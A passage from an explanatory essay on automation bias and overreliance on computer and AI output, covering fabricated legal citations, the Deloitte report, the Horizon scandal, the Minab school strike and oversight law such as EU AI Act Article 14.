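Judges have made the same assumption. In June 2025, the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out a trial court's order in a divorce case because the order relied on two cases that did not exist. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted it for the judge to sign. A month later, federal judges in New Jersey and Mississippi withdrew rulings that contained invented quotations and other errors. They told the US Senate that an intern had used ChatGPT in one case and a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, in the other. Both judges said the drafts had gone out before the usual review in their chambers. An error in a ruling can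 do more harm than one in a brief, because the opposing side has a reason to challenge a brief before the judge decides.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In 2025, Australia's employment department published a review of the computer system that helps to penalise welfare recipients who miss appointments or fail to meet other obligations. The department had agreed to pay Deloitte about A$440,000 for the review. The department and its readers assumed that the references were real. Chris Rudge, a legal scholar at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited one of his colleagues with a book she had never written. He also found references to nonexistent research and an invented quotation from a court judgment.

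Deloitte's staff or the department could have found these errors by looking up the sources before the department published the report. The department presumably relied on the reputation of the firm it was paying. It also had less reason to look for invented sources because the first version did not mention that Deloitte had used AI. A corrected version in October disclosed that the firm had used a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee.

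The department said that the corrections did not affect the report's substance or recommendations. Rudge replied that the corrections made matters worse. Where the first version had cited one invented source for a claim, the corrected version sometimes cited several real ones, which suggested to him that the original claim was not based on any particular evidence. If he is right, the false references revealed a weakness in the report's reasoning that correcting them could not fix. But a real finding can also have a false reference, so someone would have to check each claim to know how much of the report to trust.

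### Horizon, and the presumption that computers work

The British Post Office's Horizon system was ordinary accounting software, not AI, but it is a clear example of an institution assuming that a computer was right. From 1999, the subpostmasters who ran local branches had to record their transactions in it. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office assumed that the subpostmaster had lost or stolen the money. But bugs could make Horizon show a shortfall when no money was missing.

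Many subpostmasters suspected that the software was at fault but could not obtain the records to prove it. Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, kept a log of known errors, and its engineers could alter branch accounts remotely. The Post Office could have examined that evidence and compared complaints from different branches. Instead, helpline staff told many callers that nobody else had the problem, and managers demanded repayment under contracts that made subpostmasters responsible for losses.

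Courts convicted more than 900 people between 1999 and 2015 in cases that involved Horizon, and some went to prison. In December 2019, a High Court judge found that bugs had caused false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute in May 2024. The public inquiry concluded in 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

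The Post Office's Horizon system processed most transactions correctly, but that was weak evidence that any particular shortfall was real. Suppose, for illustration, that 11,000 branches each balance their accounts once a month, and that a bug creates a false shortfall in one account in 10,000. The system is right 99.99% of the time but creates about 13 false shortfalls a year. If subpostmasters steal money in 20 other cases a year, about 40% of the shortfalls that investigators see are false.

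English law made such cases harder to defend. Until 2000, a prosecutor who wanted to use a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament abolished that requirement after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, concluded that it was burdensome and served little purpose. The courts then returned to an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not. A defendant who produces such evidence can force the prosecution to prove that the computer was reliable. The subpostmasters could seldom produce any, because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the evidence.

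Returning to the old rule would create other difficulties, because criminal trials now depend on phone records, emails and card payments, and few trials involve a genuine dispute about the software. In 2020, the barrister Paul Marshall and several computing experts proposed a compromise, in which the party relying on a computer record would first disclose matters such as the system's known bugs and its security standards. If the disclosure raised doubts, that party would have to prove that the record was reliable. This would have helped the subpostmasters because the Post Office, not the defendant, would have had to produce the error log.

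Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice called for evidence on reform. It suggested treating evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, differently from material that a device merely records, such as a photograph or a text message. The presumption was still in force at the start of 2026.

The presumption fits AI even less well than it fitted Horizon. A language model that invents a case is still doing what its developers built it to do, which is to produce plausible text. Evidence that the model was "working properly" would therefore be of little use in judging whether its answer was correct. In August 2025, a committee that drafts rules for the US federal courts asked for comments on a different approach. Under the proposed rule, machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness would have to meet the same standard of reliability as expert testimony.

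### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that 156 civilians died, including 120 children, while other accounts put the number of children at 123 or more. US officials have told reporters that the United States carried out the attack.

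American military databases listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and the strike's planners assumed that the listing was correct. The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, summarises a Bloomberg investigation, which found that a wall seems to have separated the school from the base by 2017. A satellite image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and playground markings. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

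At least one analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a tool that had no link to the main target database, so the note never reached the commanders, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The article adds that staff reviewed the building several times, but no one updated the database.

The military planned its strikes with Palantir's Maven Smart System. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how Maven combined radar signals, satellite images, intercepted communications and other information into one picture of the battlefield, and suggested which unit should attack each target and how. Maven included Anthropic's Claude model at the time, but the published accounts do not establish whether Claude helped recommend the school as a target.

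Officials who worked on the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that some users expected Maven to flag out-of-date records or contradictions in the intelligence. It is not clear why. If the officials are right, these users made an error of omission by taking the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was sound. Maven could have processed a false record and still have worked as its makers intended.

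Time and staff were also short. The US military hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. In the preceding years, the Pentagon had reduced its teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90%, and the team at the command responsible for Iran had shrunk from ten people to one. None of these specialists reviewed the site before the launch. If comparing old and new satellite images took half an hour per target, checking 1,000 targets would take ten people 50 hours each, or one person more than 12 working weeks.

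Palantir denies that its software was at fault. It told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". After the strike, the company added features to check the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies, and these have reportedly caught some anomalies. This suggests that software could have done the check that some users thought was already taking place, but it does not suggest that Palantir had agreed to provide it.

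Other accounts blame people. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that reviewers who had only the old information would have had little reason to doubt the target. Lawfare blames the Pentagon's process for selecting targets, and argues that the military already has the tools to use AI responsibly. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) objects to asking whether AI made the mistake, because AI can amplify an old failure by changing the conditions in which people exercise judgment. These explanations are compatible, since the false record existed before Maven but a faster process gave people less time to discover it.

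The Pentagon could settle some of these questions by publishing its findings, which members of Congress demanded in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026), citing Bloomberg, says that by October the report had been nearly complete for months, but advisers to the defence secretary had told staff to hold it until after the elections on 3 November. O'Connor found that the report was still unpublished on 26 November. The claim that people relied too much on AI therefore comes from unnamed officials, some of whom may have reasons to blame a contractor or another part of the military.

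International law requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had failed to do so and had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It concluded that the failure "went beyond mere negligence". The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and a senior official told Bloomberg that the country does not target civilians.

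### Why these cases give no error rate

The four cases became known because something went wrong, so they can't show how often people accept AI output without checking it or how often that does harm. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, can't show this either. It mostly includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, and it does not track all fake citations. Its 1,492 American cases are few beside the tens of millions of new cases that American courts receive each year, but nobody knows how many of those involved AI or how many invented citations went unnoticed. A similar list for the United Kingdom, which Lee (2026) describes in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, combines suspected cases with confirmed ones.

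The growth of the database is also hard to interpret. Lawyers may be checking less, but more of them may also be using AI, and judges and opponents may have become better at spotting its fabrications. eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains much of the increase, because few older cases have been found. However, a court that did not suspect an invented citation in 2023 had no reason to write about it, so older cases may have gone unrecorded.

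Invented citations are probably overrepresented among the legal errors that come to light, since anyone can find them by searching for the case. When an AI misreads a real precedent or leaves out an important one, the error may do more damage but never be recorded in a database. Successful checks are also less visible. Torpey mentions an analyst whose chatbot wrongly reported that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran. US forces nearly boarded the ship. If someone had caught the mistake at the analyst's desk, the public would probably never have heard of it.

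The cases also don't show that AI performs worse than people. O'Connor compares Minab with the 1988 downing of an Iranian airliner by an American warship, which killed 290 people. Investigators blamed human error by an overwhelmed crew, and no AI was involved. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is not whether a person or a machine decides but "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". He meant studying the results of operations, which would give a military an error rate that can't be worked out from a list of disasters.

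### What lawyers must check

Courts have used existing rules to punish lawyers for invented citations. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a proper basis. The rule applies equally to a citation from a chatbot, a junior colleague or a textbook. In 2024, the American Bar Association advised that how much a lawyer should check depends on the AI tool and the task, but that lawyers remain responsible for the work.

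Penalties now go well beyond the $5,000 fine in *Mata*. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes a California lawyer who cited fictitious cases in three filings in Massachusetts. A federal judge barred the lawyer from representing the plaintiffs and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 towards the other side's costs. *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* (Amir, 2026) reports a dispute in which lawyers on both sides had used AI and the judge removed them. In June 2025, the High Court in London warned that lawyers who cite false cases could face contempt proceedings and, in the worst cases, a police investigation.

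A fine alone may give a lawyer too little reason to check. In the earlier example of an AI-drafted brief, checking 25 citations took two and a half hours. If the lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour, the check costs $750, so a $5,000 fine makes it worthwhile only if the chance of having to pay the fine for not checking is above 15%. The lawyer may also lose the case, the client and a good reputation, which is more reason to check. A client who loses a valid claim because of a bad brief may suffer far more than the lawyer.

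Some courts have added a specific duty to verify. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a change to Florida's court rules that requires filers to confirm that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". Such a rule makes it hard for lawyers to claim they didn't know they had to check. It also covers citations found with research tools that look up documents before answering, which sound safer than a general chatbot. The library cites 2025 research in which leading legal tools of this kind hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, though those were older versions and current tools may do better.

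The new duty does not cover precedents that the AI has left out. The High Court also concluded that guidance to individual lawyers was not enough, and called on the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical measures. Such measures matter because a junior lawyer may know about the duty but have a manager who allows no time to fulfil it.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places duties on developers as well as on the people who use their systems. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" AI, a category that includes many systems for hiring, credit scoring, education, policing and medical devices. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

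- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the article generally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Companies that breach these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

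These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal, since flawed advice lowered the scores even of physicians trained to evaluate AI output. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that the law focuses too much on developers, although the bias also depends on the workplace where people use the system. A developer can build a clear override button, but only the employer decides how much time a reviewer has for each case. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards under the Act should draw on research into how people work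 with AI, and that both developers and employers should be accountable for the results.

Article 14 would have made little difference in the four cases. The Act excludes AI used only for military purposes, so it would not have covered Minab even if Europeans had planned the strike. Horizon was conventional software, which generally falls outside the Act's definition of AI. The list of high-risk uses does not include a consultant using a chatbot to write a report or a lawyer using one to write a brief. It does include AI intended to help judges research the law, but it is less clear whether that covers a general chatbot used by a judge's intern.

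### Medical software in the United States

Since 2016, American law has exempted some software that advises doctors from regulation as a medical device, provided that doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations and so don't have to rely primarily on them. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify. In its 2022 guidance on the exemption, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, warned of automation bias, saying that people may rely too heavily on software that gives a single answer or that they use in an emergency, when there is little time to consider other information.

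In January 2026, the FDA relaxed the guidance. It no longer intends to enforce the device rules against some software that offers only one recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Developers can therefore leave out artificial alternatives. The ranked lists that misled radiologists suggest that adding options is not always safer, but a doctor who sees one recommendation may be less likely to think of another.

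The exemption requires that doctors be able to review the reasoning, but not that they actually do so. A hospital could buy software that meets the test and then schedule appointments so tightly that doctors have no time to review anything. The test is also hard to apply to language models, because the explanation a model writes may not describe how it reached its answer.

### Can a duty of human oversight make things worse?

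Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, argues that it can. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted decisions made by an algorithm alone, some required that officials be free to overrule it, and others demanded that human involvement be "meaningful". His argument has two steps:

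1. Research shows that people are generally unable to perform the oversight that these policies expect of them.
2. The policies therefore make flawed algorithms look acceptable without correcting them, and allow the agencies and companies behind them to avoid responsibility.

Suppose a welfare agency's algorithm wrongly rejects 500 people a year, and an official who must approve every rejection corrects 50 of these mistakes. The other 450 people are no better off than they would have been without the official. But the agency can now describe the decisions as human ones, and the review may persuade legislators to permit an algorithm they would otherwise have prohibited. In that case, the review is partly responsible for the 450 wrong rejections.

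Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for a decision at all, and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would review the justification before the agency could go ahead. An agency that planned to rely on human reviewers would have to test how many of the algorithm's errors they caught.

One could object that Green's first step is too general. Experiments show that human reviewers miss many errors, but not that they miss every one, and some reviewers do well when they have time and independent evidence. Correcting 50 wrong rejections matters a great deal to those 50 people. Green could accept this and still insist that the agency measure how many wrong rejections reviewers correct before claiming that oversight makes the algorithm safe.

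Courts can also refuse to accept token human review. EU data protection law restricts important decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company might try to avoid the restriction by adding a person who approves everything. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The ruling makes it harder to avoid the restriction this way, but somebody still has to bring a case and prove how the lender used the score.

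Green's alternative also relies on people, who may be no better at judging an algorithm before it is introduced than at judging its output afterwards. An agency can commission a favourable study, and legislators may approve it without reading it. But agencies and legislators evaluate a system once, with data on thousands of decisions, whereas a reviewer faces one decision after another with little sign of which are wrong. The two kinds of oversight can also be combined. The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to test accuracy and manage risks as well as provide for human oversight, so Green's criticism applies less strongly to the Act than to a policy that requires only a human reviewer.

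### Who takes the blame?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, even if that person had little control over what happened. In her comparison, this protects the technology and the company behind it the way a crumple zone protects the people in a car, by absorbing the force of a crash.

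In 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone, and that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly and had no adequate plan to address their complacency. Uber had also given one person the kind of monitoring task that Bainbridge had called impossible. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

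Blaming the nearest person is fairer when that person had the information, time and authority to catch the error. Schwartz and LoDuca had all three, and could have discovered within minutes that the cases were invented. The subpostmasters who were taken to court had none of them. The planners of the Minab strike fall in between. They could have looked for the school on a public map, but their database was wrong, they had little time, and their superiors had cut the staff responsible for such checks.

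Holding professionals responsible also has a practical advantage, because the person who signs the work is often the last one able to stop an error. If lawyers could blame the software, they would have less reason to check its output. But if users are always held liable, developers have less reason to make errors rare or easy to detect. The law can make both liable, and the courts can divide the loss according to what each could have done to prevent it.

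The EU's new product liability directive moves some of the risk to developers. It covers products sold from 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. A court can order a company to disclose evidence about how its product works. If technical complexity would still make the case excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume that the product was defective once the injured person shows that a defect is likely. This is close to the opposite of the English presumption that computers work correctly. But individuals can claim compensation under the directive only for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, not for purely financial losses, so a client who lost a lawsuit because of an invented citation would still have to sue the lawyer.
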